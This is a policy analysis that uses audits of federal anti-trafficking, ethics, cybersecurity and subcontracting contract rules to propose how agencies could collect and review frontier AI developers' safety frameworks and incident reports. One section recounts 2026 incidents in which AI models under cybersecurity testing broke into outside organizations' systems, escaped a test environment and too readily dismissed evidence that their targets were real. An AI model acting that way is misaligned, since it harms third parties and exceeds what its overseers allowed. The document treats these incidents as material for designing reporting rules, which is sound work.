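USAID OIG's *Counter-Trafficking in Persons* (2023) examined 27 of the 99 awards managed by three of the agency's offices in Asia. The auditors found deficiencies in all 27, which included grants as well as contracts. Most of the officials they interviewed had limited familiarity with the trafficking rules, and the three offices had no system for enforcing them.

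According to GAO's account of that audit, ten of the 27 recipients had no compliance plan, and none of the other 17 plans contained all the minimum elements. Eighteen awards lacked at least one required certificate. Seven lacked the correct trafficking clause in the solicitation, the award or both, so the government cannot assume that its standard contract language is always included.

| Audit | Contracts or awards examined | Plans the auditors reviewed | Plans that met all their criteria |
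|---|---|---|---|
| State Department OIG, 2022 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| USAID OIG, 2023 | 27 | 17 | 0 |
| GAO, 2024 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

### Whether a general statement in SAM.gov is enough

Some of the certificates may be missing because of a disagreement about whether the statements companies make in SAM.gov, the System for Award Management, count as the certificates that the trafficking rules require. Companies that want to sell to the government generally register there and make a standard set of statements every year, which includes language about trafficking.

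The four agencies gave GAO different answers about whether SAM.gov satisfied the requirements for a certificate before award and another each year afterward. Defense thought it satisfied both. State accepted it only for the pre-award certificate, and Homeland Security accepted it for neither. USAID rejected it for the annual certificate and left the pre-award question to OMB.

OMB's 2019 guidance treats each certificate as specific to one contract, and an OMB official told GAO that the SAM.gov statements were not sufficient. But when GAO pointed out that agencies disagreed, OMB officials repeated the FAR's wording. GAO recommended that OMB clarify whether the statements are sufficient. OMB preferred to make the statements in SAM.gov match what the FAR requires, and GAO agreed that removing the trafficking language from the site would be one way to avoid confusion. GAO reports that OMB was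 still deciding what to do as of September 2025.

The 2022 audit shows why a general statement is a poor substitute. All 16 contractors that the State Department OIG studied had certified in SAM.gov that they had read and understood the trafficking clause, including the duty to develop a plan. The auditors never received plans for three of them, and one of the three admitted it had not written one. A company can easily accept a long list of standard terms without noticing that one of them requires it to produce a document.

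The argument for SAM.gov is that a single annual statement saves work for companies with many contracts, and officials can find it without searching through individual files. An AI certificate could keep these advantages, because most of a safety framework applies to the whole developer. The rule would have to specify where the developer files the certificate, which models it covers and whether agencies need anything else. Otherwise each agency might again decide for itself what to accept.

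### State's rule that bidders submit their plans

State responded to the 2022 audit with guidance that, since May 2023, has required bidders to include their compliance plans in their proposals when the plan requirement applies. Contracting officials then compare each plan with a checklist of federal and departmental requirements. State moved the rule into its acquisition manual in October 2023. It also ran workshops, and officials said almost two-thirds of its acquisition workforce had attended them over two years.

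The new rule applied to one of the contracts in GAO's sample, but the contracting officer did not follow it. The solicitation made the plan due 30 days after award instead of with the proposal. Officials then did not request it on time because the project was running late, and it arrived about seven months after award.

One contract is weak evidence of how the rule works in general, but State's first review of contract files found continued gaps in compliance with the trafficking requirements, according to GAO. State began reviewing the files in March 2024 and had completed the first review by June 2026. It planned a second review and a team to reassess its whole approach.

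State's rule is still an improvement. It gives officials a clear instruction and a checklist, and a bidder without a plan will learn that it needs one before it wins the contract. But the rule adds a step for the same busy officials who were already skipping other steps. It would probably work better if the agency's software enforced it, for example by blocking an award until someone had uploaded the plan and recorded a review.

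### Progress since the 2024 audit

GAO made nine recommendations, and the four agencies agreed with all those addressed to them. As of its latest updates, which run to August 2026, GAO had closed one, considered three partially addressed and left five open.

The closed recommendation asked Homeland Security to review a sample of its contracts. The department did so in fiscal year 2025 and found that most met the requirements, but some lacked the trafficking clause or records of the certificates. In June 2025, it also gave contracting officers a checklist of warning signs and told them to refer a contract to a labor adviser if any applied. Officials said that no high-risk contracts had come up by August 2026. That may be true, since most of the department's work is domestic, but officials may also still be inclined to see their own contracts as safe.

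Two years after the audit, the Defense Department was still studying whether a pilot project on construction contracts would be feasible. As of December 2025, USAID had given GAO no further information, and the administration had by then dismantled the agency. USAID's inspector general lists only one of its own five recommendations as open, which concerns the design of aid programs. An auditor can close a recommendation once an agency has issued new guidance or training, so a closed recommendation does not prove that contractors' plans have improved.

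GAO recommended that agencies identify their riskiest purchases and respond with measures such as obtaining and verifying the plans. It did not recommend collecting every plan, so many would remain unread even if the agencies did everything it asked. This selective approach is reasonable for agencies with thousands of contracts and few specialists. At the Defense Department, for example, one person handled anti-trafficking contracting policy along with other subjects.

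### Ethics programs are harder to audit

The ethics clause gives auditors fewer documents to count, because contractors do not certify their programs every year or submit them. In a 2009 report on defense contractors, GAO found that the Defense Department could improve its oversight of their ethics programs. A 2011 rule made contract administrators responsible for ensuring that these programs exist.

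Assigning responsibility was necessary, but the trafficking audits suggest it is not enough. State had made its representatives responsible for monitoring, and most of those in the 2022 sample did none. Checking an ethics program would be harder than checking whether a plan contains five elements, because an administrator would have to ask for the code, the training records and the company's latest review of its own controls, and then judge whether the system worked.

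### What the audits can and cannot establish

None of the three trafficking audits shows what share of all contractors have a complete plan. The auditors chose which contracts to review, often picking large or risky ones, so their results do not apply to contracts in general. The one statistical sample, State's 80 contracts, supports conclusions only about whether contracts included the clause. Combining the audits gives two complete plans out of 36, but that rate is not reliable either, because the auditors used different criteria and one sample included grants.

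The problem is hard to blame on a few careless officials. Three separate audit teams looked at different agencies, regions and years, and each found missing plans, incomplete plans and officials who had not asked for them. The teams looked mainly at contracts that should have received extra attention, and there is no obvious reason to expect better paperwork for smaller and safer ones.

A missing or poor plan also doesn't mean that a company abuses its workers. Contracting officials told GAO that they knew of no trafficking allegations on any of the 12 contracts. A company with a perfect plan may have copied it from the internet and may ignore it. The audits are best read as evidence of how the government handles a required document when it leaves collection to the discretion of generalists and gives them little reason to read it.

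### Who should receive AI safety frameworks

Collecting plans only on request saves officials' time, but this matters little for AI frameworks because there are so few that one federal office could read them all in full. The State Department's Office of Inspector General found 4,536 of the department's overseas contracts worth more than $550,000 each over about eight and a half years. In its comparison of frontier safety policies, METR counted only 12 that deal with accountability.

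Leaving the request to contracting officers would also repeat the mistake of judging risk by the purchase. An officer who buys a chatbot to summarize letters will naturally consider the purchase harmless. The developer's models might still be able to help with a serious cyberattack, and the officer couldn't tell this from the purchase. The duty to submit a plan should therefore depend on the developer, as coverage would.

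Each covered developer could file its framework once with the central office, along with any unpublished details the office needs. It would file again whenever the framework changed, and send the release record for each major new model. The contract should list these documents as deliverables with dates, so that no vendor can claim it didn't know they were required. A seven-month delay, like the one on State's contract, could leave agencies using a new model for most of the time it is in service before anyone had read about its safeguards.

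If the office's public list of covered developers also showed whether each had filed a complete and current framework, the contracting officer would have little left to do. That would address the worry about slowing down purchases, since the office would already have done its review.

Some developers may object that test results on biological weapons or cyberattacks would be dangerous if they leaked. The office could read the most sensitive material at the developer's premises or keep it on classified systems. The published framework should not raise this problem.

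### The staff and expertise a reviewer would need

Checking that a framework contains every required element is clerical work that a trained reader could do in a day. A second reader would be worthwhile, because a contracting officer approved an anti-trafficking compliance plan that GAO found incomplete.

Judging a plan's contents requires people who have tested AI models themselves. If a developer reports that its model did not reach the biological weapons threshold, a reviewer would need to know whether the questions were hard enough, whether the testers tried seriously to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the result rules out the model giving an attacker real help. This takes a biologist and someone who understands model evaluations. The office would also need cybersecurity researchers and specialists in protecting model weights.

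The office could be small if its staff only read documents. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 12 developers each release four major models a year. If three specialists each spent a week on every release record, that would take 144 person-weeks. Two weeks for the same three people on each developer's framework would add 72. At 45 working weeks a year, the office would need about five full-time specialists, plus managers, lawyers and clerical staff. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the office would still be small.

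Repeating the developers' tests would cost much more, because the office would need secure computers, access to the models before release, and enough staff to run long experiments on short notice. It could begin by repeating a few tests each year, without telling developers in advance which ones. Even occasional checks would give developers a reason to report their results carefully.

Hiring may be the hardest part. The people best able to judge these tests can earn far more at the companies they would be reviewing, and many will have worked there or hope to. The office would need authority to pay more than normal government salaries and rules to keep reviewers away from their former employers' frameworks. Borrowing experts from other agencies would help, but only if the work was part of their job. The State Department's trafficking experts told GAO that a more thorough analysis of the department's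 suppliers would be valuable but that they lacked the resources to do it.

The rule should also require the office to reply to each framework in writing by a fixed date, listing any missing elements and setting a deadline for adding them. Collecting frameworks without responding could be worse than not collecting them, because a vendor accused of fraud might argue that the government had its weak framework for a year, raised no objection and kept paying. The rule should state that neither a reply nor the lack of one certifies that the developer's models are safe.

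## Reporting violations and imposing penalties

Both clauses require contractors to report misconduct, but contractors must report suspected trafficking much sooner than suspected fraud. Neither clause would clearly have required a report when AI models broke into outside organizations' computer systems during tests in 2026. The government can impose many penalties for trafficking, but in one well-documented case the Army said it could not properly feed its troops without the contractor it was trying to discipline.

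### When a report is due

| | Trafficking clause | Ethics clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Credible information" from any source that alleges a violation | "Credible evidence" that someone has committed a listed offense |
| Conduct covered | Any practice the clause prohibits, such as withholding passports | Federal crimes involving fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery or illegal gratuities, and civil violations of the False Claims Act |
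| Deadline | "Immediately" | "Timely," in writing |
| Recipient | Contracting officer and Inspector General | Inspector General, with a copy to the contracting officer |

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025) requires contractors to report credible allegations, such as a credible text message about confiscated passports, even if nobody has verified them yet. Contractors must also report any action they take against those responsible.

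If an employee instead says that a colleague took a bribe, the company can investigate first. The FAR councils explained in 2008 that "credible evidence" was a higher standard than the "reasonable grounds to believe" in their draft, and that it gave a company time to examine the evidence before deciding whether to disclose. The clause sets no deadline in days, and neither clause defines "credible."

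The early trigger suits trafficking because workers may be suffering while the company investigates, but it means officials will receive some false allegations. The later trigger should produce better-founded reports, but it makes it easier for a company's lawyers to decide that the evidence is not credible yet.

### Confidentiality and the three-year rule

Competitors and potential plaintiffs would want to read a company's disclosure of a crime, so the ethics clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the government to safeguard disclosures that the company marks "confidential" or "proprietary," as far as the law allows. Officials must notify the company before releasing them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. But they may pass the documents to any executive agency with jurisdiction, including the Justice Department. The trafficking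 clause does not promise similar confidentiality.

Both clauses require full cooperation with investigators, but a company keeps its attorney-client privilege and may conduct its own investigation.

Under the ethics clause's internal control requirements, the reporting duty also continues for at least three years after the final payment on a contract. Most AI vendors would be exempt from those requirements, including the three-year rule.

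The FAR's separate debarment rules largely close this gap. They allow the government to suspend or debar any contractor if one of its principals knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of the listed offenses or of a significant overpayment. The disclosure requirement lasts until three years after final payment. A principal is an owner, director, officer or senior manager, such as the head of a division. If a division head learns of false invoices two years after the last payment and doesn't disclose them, the whole company could lose its federal business.

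This rule gives senior people a strong reason to report violations they know about but less reason to look for others, because the penalty depends on a principal's knowledge. The ethics clause's hotline and audits should alert managers to violations, but commercial sellers do not have to set them up.

### Penalties, and credit for following a plan

A contractor can face penalties under the trafficking clause without any proof that it abused a worker. Failing to keep a required compliance plan, report an allegation or cooperate with investigators is enough. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists these remedies, in addition to any others the government has:

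- requiring the contractor to remove an employee from the contract;
- requiring it to end a subcontract;
- suspending payments until it fixes the problem;
- withholding an award fee, which is a bonus for good performance;
- declining an option to extend the contract;
- terminating the contract for default or cause;
- suspending or debarring the company.

When choosing among penalties, the contracting officer may treat a compliance plan or awareness program as a mitigating factor if the contractor had it at the time of the violation, was following the plan, and took appropriate remedial action, which may include compensating victims. If the officer ordered the contractor to stop an alleged violation or enforce its plan and the contractor failed to do so, the officer may count that failure against it.

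Mitigation credit reduces the penalty for a company that followed its compliance plan, because even a careful company can have a dishonest subcontractor. If it faced the same penalty as a company that had done nothing, it would have less reason to spend money on prevention. The credit also gives companies a reason to keep records, since they will have to show that they followed the plan. Under the FAR's general debarment rules, officials should similarly consider whether a company had effective internal controls and reported the problem promptly.

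A company could earn the credit for promising very little, because a vague plan is easy to comply with. The aggravating factor is also hard to use, because officials rarely ask for the plans and so are unlikely to order a contractor to enforce one.

The credit's value also depends on the chance of a penalty. Suppose a penalty would cost a company $10 million, the chance of receiving one is 1 in 100, and following a plan would halve it. The credit would then be worth $50,000 on average. That could pay for a short anti-trafficking plan but not for a team that tests advanced AI models.

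A company that reports a violation may still be punished. DoD OIG (2026), a report by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General, lists a case in which a California defense contractor and a private equity firm agreed in July 2025 to pay $1.75 million over cybersecurity violations. The case arose from a voluntary disclosure.

### How often contractors report and agencies act

Contractors do use the ethics disclosure system. A fact sheet from the same office, DoW OIG (2026), reports 410 contractor disclosures of fraud, conflicts of interest and bribery. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the Pentagon's newer name. The fact sheet does not give the period covered or the number of disclosures that led to penalties, so the figure shows only that companies report some misconduct.

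Formal action on trafficking is much rarer. GAO found that the debarment offices at Defense, State, Homeland Security and USAID received no referrals of substantiated trafficking allegations in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

Those zeros do not mean that nothing happened. Debarring officials at the Defense Department learned of several cases because contractors had reported them:

- The Army debarred a person whose employer had fired them for buying sex.
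- The Navy had suspended a contractor's employee in fiscal 2021, after the employer learned from the news that the employee faced charges of trafficking a minor. It was still monitoring the case.
- The Army was considering action after a prime contractor reported that its subcontractor had withheld workers' passports and failed to process their work permits.

In all three cases, the contractor reported someone else. A company can much more easily report an employee it has just fired, or a subcontractor it can replace, than its own management. The cases support a duty to report, but they do not show that companies will readily report themselves.

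Some allegations never reached a debarring official. The Army Corps of Engineers learned from worker surveys and a contractor that subcontractors on two contracts had allegedly withheld pay and a passport, among other things. The Defense Department's Inspector General and Army investigators declined to investigate because the prime contractors were addressing the allegations. Leaving the matter to the contractors may have been the quickest way to help the workers, but it produced no independent finding about what had happened. When GAO reported, the Corps was still receiving new information about possible violations on one of the contracts.

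GAO's 2021 audit, which covered a longer period, reported that the Defense Department Inspector General closed 15 trafficking investigations involving contractors in fiscal years 2015 through 2020. Two led to action against a company, one a debarment of almost three years and the other a compliance agreement. In other cases the Army sent a letter of concern, or a "cure notice" that gave the contractor ten days to fix the problem or lose the contract. The Army also proposed one debarment that was overturned before it became final.

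Counts of sanctions can make enforcement look broader than it is. According to POGO, a group that monitors government contracting, the State Department reported that the Pentagon had imposed 22 suspensions and six debarments over trafficking in fiscal 2017. Fifteen of the suspensions applied to a single company, its subsidiaries and its employees.

Even when the Army acted, other agencies might not have learned why. Contracting officers must check a federal database of contractors' records before awarding more than $250,000, but GAO found that the Army had not labeled either the debarment or the compliance agreement as related to trafficking. The Inspector General also had trouble getting officials to keep good records. DoD OIG's *Followup of Report No. DODIG-2019-088* (2022) concluded that the office had wrongly closed three of its own earlier recommendations, including one about recording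 contractors' past performance.

### The food-service contractor in Kuwait

The compliance agreement came from the Kuwait case that GAO cited as a warning against judging risk by whether a site has a guarded gate. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Combat Trafficking in Persons in Kuwait* (2019) describes the case without naming the company, but the details match those of Tamimi Global, a Saudi firm that POGO identified. Tamimi had a $134 million contract to run military dining halls. According to the agreement, it promised workers from Bangladesh 100 Kuwaiti dinars a month but paid many of them 40, below the legal minimum of 60. Tamimi disputed some of the facts but accepted that legal grounds for debarment existed.

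The Army had early warnings. In 2014, defense officials sent the contractor three notices for failing to pay the minimum wage and to give workers proper employment agreements. The investigation that led to penalties began after an Army inspector noticed signs of trafficking at a dining hall in 2016. The inspector, one of a team of two, recognized the signs partly because he had been trafficked as a child.

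In August 2016 the Army issued a cure notice listing 12 violations. By the end of the year it had rejected three of the company's plans for fixing them. But it still needed the company to keep providing meals. When the Army looked for a replacement that November, 23 companies expressed interest, and it rejected them all. In January 2017 it gave the company another extension without competition. Officials wrote that the alternative was to serve packaged field rations at every meal, costing $575,000 a day.

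The Army proposed to debar the company two months later and suspended it in April. That July, the contracting officer told the debarring official that the company could not be trusted to comply once the Army stopped watching. The official nevertheless lifted the suspension later that month and signed a three-year agreement with the company. The agreement required an independent monitor and a stronger ethics program but imposed no fine.

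The agreement's results were mixed. DoD OIG reported that by November 2017, conditions in what appears to have been the company's camp for workers had improved compared with neighboring camps. But in January 2018 the company suggested that the Army could save money by not insisting on Kuwait's minimum wage. A new contractor won the work in February, and in May the Army said the 2016 cure notice was still open because the old contractor had not fully corrected its violations.

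The threat of debarment probably helped the Army get an agreement, since the company accepted a monitor on the day its suspension ended. But the Army's options were limited because it depended on the company. It had bought the dining hall buildings from the company for $7 million in September 2016 to prepare for a change, but took another 17 months to hire a replacement.

### Would either trigger have covered the 2026 AI incidents?

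Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

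Suppose a vendor with both clauses in its contracts had the same incidents. The trafficking clause would plainly not apply. The ethics clause might seem to, because the main federal computer crime law is in Title 18 and its heading includes the word "fraud." But a vendor would have three good reasons to think that no report was due:

- **No human offender.** The clause covers crimes by a principal, employee, agent or subcontractor. It defines an agent as an "individual" with authority to act for the company, so an AI agent does not count.
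- **No obvious crime.** Computer crimes generally require intent, and the staff running the tests believed that the models could not reach the internet.
- **No connection to a contract.** The duty covers offenses connected with a government contract or subcontract. A developer's routine tests of a new model usually are not.

GSA's 72-hour notice requirement would not clearly apply either, because it covers violations of GSA's own clause. State deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents apply only to events that meet each law's definition of such an incident, and California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a model that deceives its developer.

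Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway, and its account can help test how a reporting rule would work. The company began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. On the first day of the review, Anthropic found signs that its models might have reached the internet and stopped its cybersecurity tests. It identified the three incidents on July 24, notified the affected organizations on July 27, and published its report on July 30.

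Under the trafficking clause's "credible information" standard, the duty to report would probably have begun on July 23. Under a "credible evidence" standard, it might have begun a day later, when the company had confirmed what happened. The delay could be much longer at a company reluctant to confirm bad news.

A more serious delay came before either date. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and the fourth in January. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. A rule requiring reports within an hour of discovery would not have helped them during those months, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

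Anthropic's understanding of the incidents also changed. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed some in which a model had internet access. After finding the fourth incident among the missed records, the company searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behavior. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and too readily dismissed evidence that their targets were real.

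### What an AI trigger would have to say

An AI reporting rule should be based on what the model did, whether or not a person committed a crime. It should copy the trafficking clause's early trigger and allow for the likelihood that first reports will contain mistakes. An illustrative version might read:

The developer shall notify the central office within 72 hours of receiving credible information, from any source, that

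1. during training, testing or internal use, one of its models entered, altered or took data from a computer system without the owner's permission, whether or not any person intended this;
2. someone gained unauthorized access to the weights of an advanced model;
3. the developer released or used a model without a test or safeguard that its framework required.

The developer must warn affected organizations as soon as it can identify them, send the office a full report within 30 days, and promptly correct any report that turns out to be wrong.

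The words "from any source" would cover incidents that outside testers find, which a rule limited to the developer's own tests would not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. The institute had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access during its own test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

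The first item excludes customers' use of a model because criminals may try to misuse a popular model thousands of times a day. Reports of misuse would need a higher threshold, such as serious harm or a newly discovered way around a safeguard. The rule also should not cover a model that attacks only simulated targets in a properly sealed test, since that is the purpose of the test.

The framework should require developers to check the records of risky tests soon after each test ends, so that violations don't go undiscovered for months. Without that duty, developers under a strict reporting rule could benefit from not looking. They would also need to know that finding and reporting their own mistakes would count strongly in their favor.

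The ethics clause's confidentiality terms are a good starting point for incident reports, which may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But the central office would need permission to warn other developers. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published what went wrong. If OpenAI had sent its report only to an Inspector General, Anthropic might have found its own incidents much later.

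### Penalties a frontier vendor would believe

Debarring a leading AI vendor would be hard because, as with the caterer, agencies have few comparable suppliers. Staff may also have built their daily work around one company's models. The vendor's rivals may have had the same kind of incident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents nine days apart, so debarring every company that had one could have excluded two of the leading developers at once.

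The government may be willing to exclude a frontier developer. In 2026 it ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company sought limits on military use. Replacing a model can also be quicker than replacing a contractor that feeds several bases. But the Anthropic dispute was not about a hidden safety failure, and it gives vendors a reason to fear that officials could use safety penalties to settle other disagreements. The rule should therefore state the grounds for each penalty and require officials to give written reasons.

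Under the FAR, debarment is supposed to protect the government, not to punish the company. A vendor that found a serious problem, reported it and fixed it would have a strong case for keeping its federal business. Debarment makes more sense when senior managers knowingly hide an incident or falsify test results, because the government can no longer rely on what the company reports. Reserving debarment for concealment would also make the threat more credible, since officials would not have to repeat it after every accident.

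For most other failures, smaller penalties would work better:

| Penalty | Where it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cure notice with a deadline | Almost any violation | Needs a further penalty behind it; the one in Kuwait was still open after 21 months |
| Pause on agencies' adopting the vendor's new models | Missed tests, late reports or weak safeguards | Does not help if the problem is in a model that agencies already use |
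| Independent monitor | Repeated failures, or as an alternative to debarment | Few people have the expertise, and the developer may be their next employer |
| Withheld payments | Large contracts | Almost worthless on a $1 deal |
| Declining to renew | A vendor that does not improve | Agencies need a replacement ready |

The pause on new models is probably the most useful penalty. Agencies could keep using the models they have, so officials could impose the pause without causing a crisis. It would also put the vendor at a disadvantage, because rivals could offer newer models in the meantime. The central office could mark the pause on its public list of developers and lift it once the vendor had completed the missing test or repaired the safeguard.

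Removing an employee from the contract, the mildest remedy under the trafficking rules, would have much less effect. The people who decide how to train and test a model usually do not work on any government contract, so they would be unaffected even if an agency removed every employee assigned to its account.

An agency can make the heavier penalties more believable by preparing to switch vendors before a violation occurs. It could keep its data in formats that other systems can read, test a second vendor's model on its most important tasks, and avoid tools that work with only one company's products.

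## Stronger review, and whether required plans change conduct

Auditors found many anti-trafficking plans missing or incomplete, but their reports do not establish why. Companies may treat every required plan as paperwork, or they may neglect only the plans that nobody reads. Four other kinds of contract rule help to separate these explanations, because under each the government is supposed to do more than accept a signature. It may have the company's systems inspected, approve a plan before work starts, or withhold money.

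### Outside assessments for cybersecurity

Since 2017, defense contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, have had to follow SP 800-171, a set of security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 110 requirements cover matters such as login security and staff training. For eight years, the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research center.

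Two audits showed that this worked badly. The Secretary of Defense requested the first, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents in a little over three years, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate the contracts of only nine. Defense One's *Contractors fail to secure sensitive DOD information* (2019) lists basic failures, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and administrators who gave users access that did not match their jobs.

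Nine companies are too few to represent the whole industry, but the finding about the government is more general. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defense agencies had no processes to verify that contractors were using the required controls. CSIS recounts that in 2022 the Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the standards. The False Claims Act already applied to these companies, so the threat of triple damages had not been enough to make them comply.

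Congress told the Pentagon in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It mostly kept the existing security requirements and changed who checks them. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who assesses the company |
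|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside organization every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the company itself |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected controls. Government assessors must check an assessment organization's own systems against the Level 2 requirements before it can assess anyone else.

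The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. Phase I began on November 10, 2025 and required only self-assessments for most purposes. Phase II would have made outside assessments a common condition of winning contracts from November 10, 2026. Government-led Level 3 assessments would have followed a year later, and the rules would have applied to all covered contracts by November 2028.

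Phase II never started because the Pentagon suspended it and all later milestones on July 13, 2026, as the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors must still meet the NIST standards, assess themselves and submit to selected government checks. As of late 2026, defense cybersecurity therefore depends mainly on self-assessment again, seven years after auditors showed its weaknesses.

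### Why the Pentagon suspended CMMC

The Pentagon's main reason was the burden on small companies, and one senior official cited "paralyzing costs." But the cost of an assessment is different from the cost of meeting the standards. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration (SBA) put the total cost as high as $594,000, which includes fixing weak systems. If both estimates are roughly right, the assessment accounts for about a sixth of the total, and most of the rest would pay for security the company should already have had.

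Companies' own comments are consistent with this. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the cybersecurity vendor Hive Systems, summarizes a Federal News Network investigation of 997 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection. Some also cited the cost of outside assessments. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), more than half of respondents supported the pause. Their support is understandable, because an outside assessment can force a company to pay for controls it has claimed to have for years.

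Some of the burden did come from CMMC itself. Large contractors demanded Level 2 compliance from small suppliers whose work involved no controlled information, in case later work did. A company seeking its first defense contract might also have to pay for an assessment before it could compete, which favors companies already in the market.

The Pentagon also had too few assessors. It relies on about 200,000 companies, although only some of them would have needed an outside assessment. GAO found that by December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. Pentagon officials thought they could handle a shortage by waiving assessments, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose of verifying that companies comply.

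CMMC was also still using the previous revision of SP 800-171, although NIST had published a new one in May 2024. Officials of the program's accreditation and training bodies told GAO that they might need up to a year to update courses and examinations once the rules changed. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has since said the program should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time.

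The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, argues that the Pentagon can choose only among self-assessment, government inspection and outside certification. It contends that self-assessment has failed and that the government cannot build a large enough inspection force. The organization has an obvious interest in outside certification, but the audits support its claim that self-assessment has failed. Its argument against government inspection depends on there being thousands of companies to inspect, so it is weak when applied to frontier AI.

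The Pentagon has not settled on a replacement. In questions reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, it asked industry, among other things, whether self-assessments had improved security or companies "performed [them] only for compliance purposes." *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that a task force has since outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, they include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower restart of Phase II. These were still only options at the end of October.

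### Withholding money for poor business systems

The Pentagon pays many large contractors for their actual costs, so a faulty accounting system can cause it to overpay for years. Its rules on contractor business systems cover six kinds of system: accounting, cost estimating, purchasing, materials management, government property, and earned value management, which compares a project's progress with its budget and schedule. Congress ordered the program in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011. The final rule followed in February 2012 and set out this procedure:

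1. Government auditors or specialists examine a system and report any deficiency serious enough to make its information unreliable.
2. The contracting officer makes an initial decision, and the contractor has 30 days to respond.
3. If the officer still finds a serious deficiency, the officer withholds 5 percent of certain payments, or up to 10 percent if several systems are deficient.
4. If the contractor submits an acceptable correction plan within 45 days and is carrying it out, the officer reduces the 5 percent to 2 percent.
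5. Once the contractor has fixed the system, the officer releases the money.

A contractor that bills $20 million a month would have $1 million withheld each month, or $400,000 with an acceptable correction plan. The contractor eventually gets the money back, so the penalty is the delay. Withholding is easier to use than debarment because the agency can keep buying from the contractor, as the Army had to do with its caterer in Kuwait.

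The rule also leaves the contracting officer little discretion over the amount, unlike the trafficking clause with its list of possible penalties.

The program's main weakness has been a lack of audits. In *Contractor Business Systems* (2019), GAO reported that the Defense Contract Audit Agency had done few of these audits in the previous six years while it worked through a backlog of other audits. The agency planned to do many more, but GAO thought its success would depend on whether it could shift staff and hire private accounting firms for other work. The Pentagon's Inspector General had also found in 2015 that even when auditors reported deficiencies, contracting officers often made their decisions late and did not always withhold payments.

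Neither review measured whether the threat of withholding made contractors' records more accurate, but both show that an automatic penalty is unreliable when the audit that triggers it is unreliable.

### Small business plans and unused damages

Large companies that win sizable federal contracts must usually submit a plan to give some of their subcontracted work to small businesses. The plan sets percentage goals for several groups, such as companies owned by women or by disabled veterans. It also names the person who runs the program and describes how the company will find suitable suppliers. Unlike the trafficking rules, the subcontracting rules require the contracting officer to find the plan acceptable before awarding the contract. A company that refuses to submit and negotiate a plan cannot win the contract.

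The contractor must then report its progress. If it misses a goal because it did not make a good-faith effort, it owes liquidated damages, which the contract fixes in advance. The damages equal the shortfall, so a company that promised $10 million to small businesses and delivered $7 million would owe $3 million.

The good-faith test makes this penalty much harder to impose. The contract clause defines a lack of good faith as a willful or intentional failure to follow the plan. Missing a goal is therefore not enough, and the contractor may explain that suitable suppliers were too expensive or did not exist. The official would need evidence of what the contractor tried to do. Agencies seem to have collected these damages very rarely.

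Poor monitoring makes it harder to find evidence on whether required plans change conduct. For *Small Business Subcontracting* (2020), GAO reviewed 26 contracts at four agencies. On 14 of them, contracting officers had not ensured that the contractor submitted the required progress reports. On about half, agencies could not show that they had followed the procedures for letting SBA's specialists review the plan. SBA could document almost none of the compliance reviews it conducted in fiscal years 2016 through 2018.

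Approval before award is therefore useful but limited. The rules do not allow an award without the plan, so a contracting officer has to deal with it to finish a purchase. After award, a missing progress report does not stop the contract. The trafficking audits found a similar pattern.

### Accepting a safety plan before dangerous work

Construction contracts tie approval more closely to the work. Under the FAR's accident prevention clause, a contractor doing long or hazardous construction must submit a written safety plan that analyzes the main hazards, and must discuss it with the contracting officer before starting work. The Army Corps of Engineers adds detailed requirements in its safety manual, EM 385-1-1, which applies to defense construction generally. The contractor cannot begin work on site until the government accepts its accident prevention plan.

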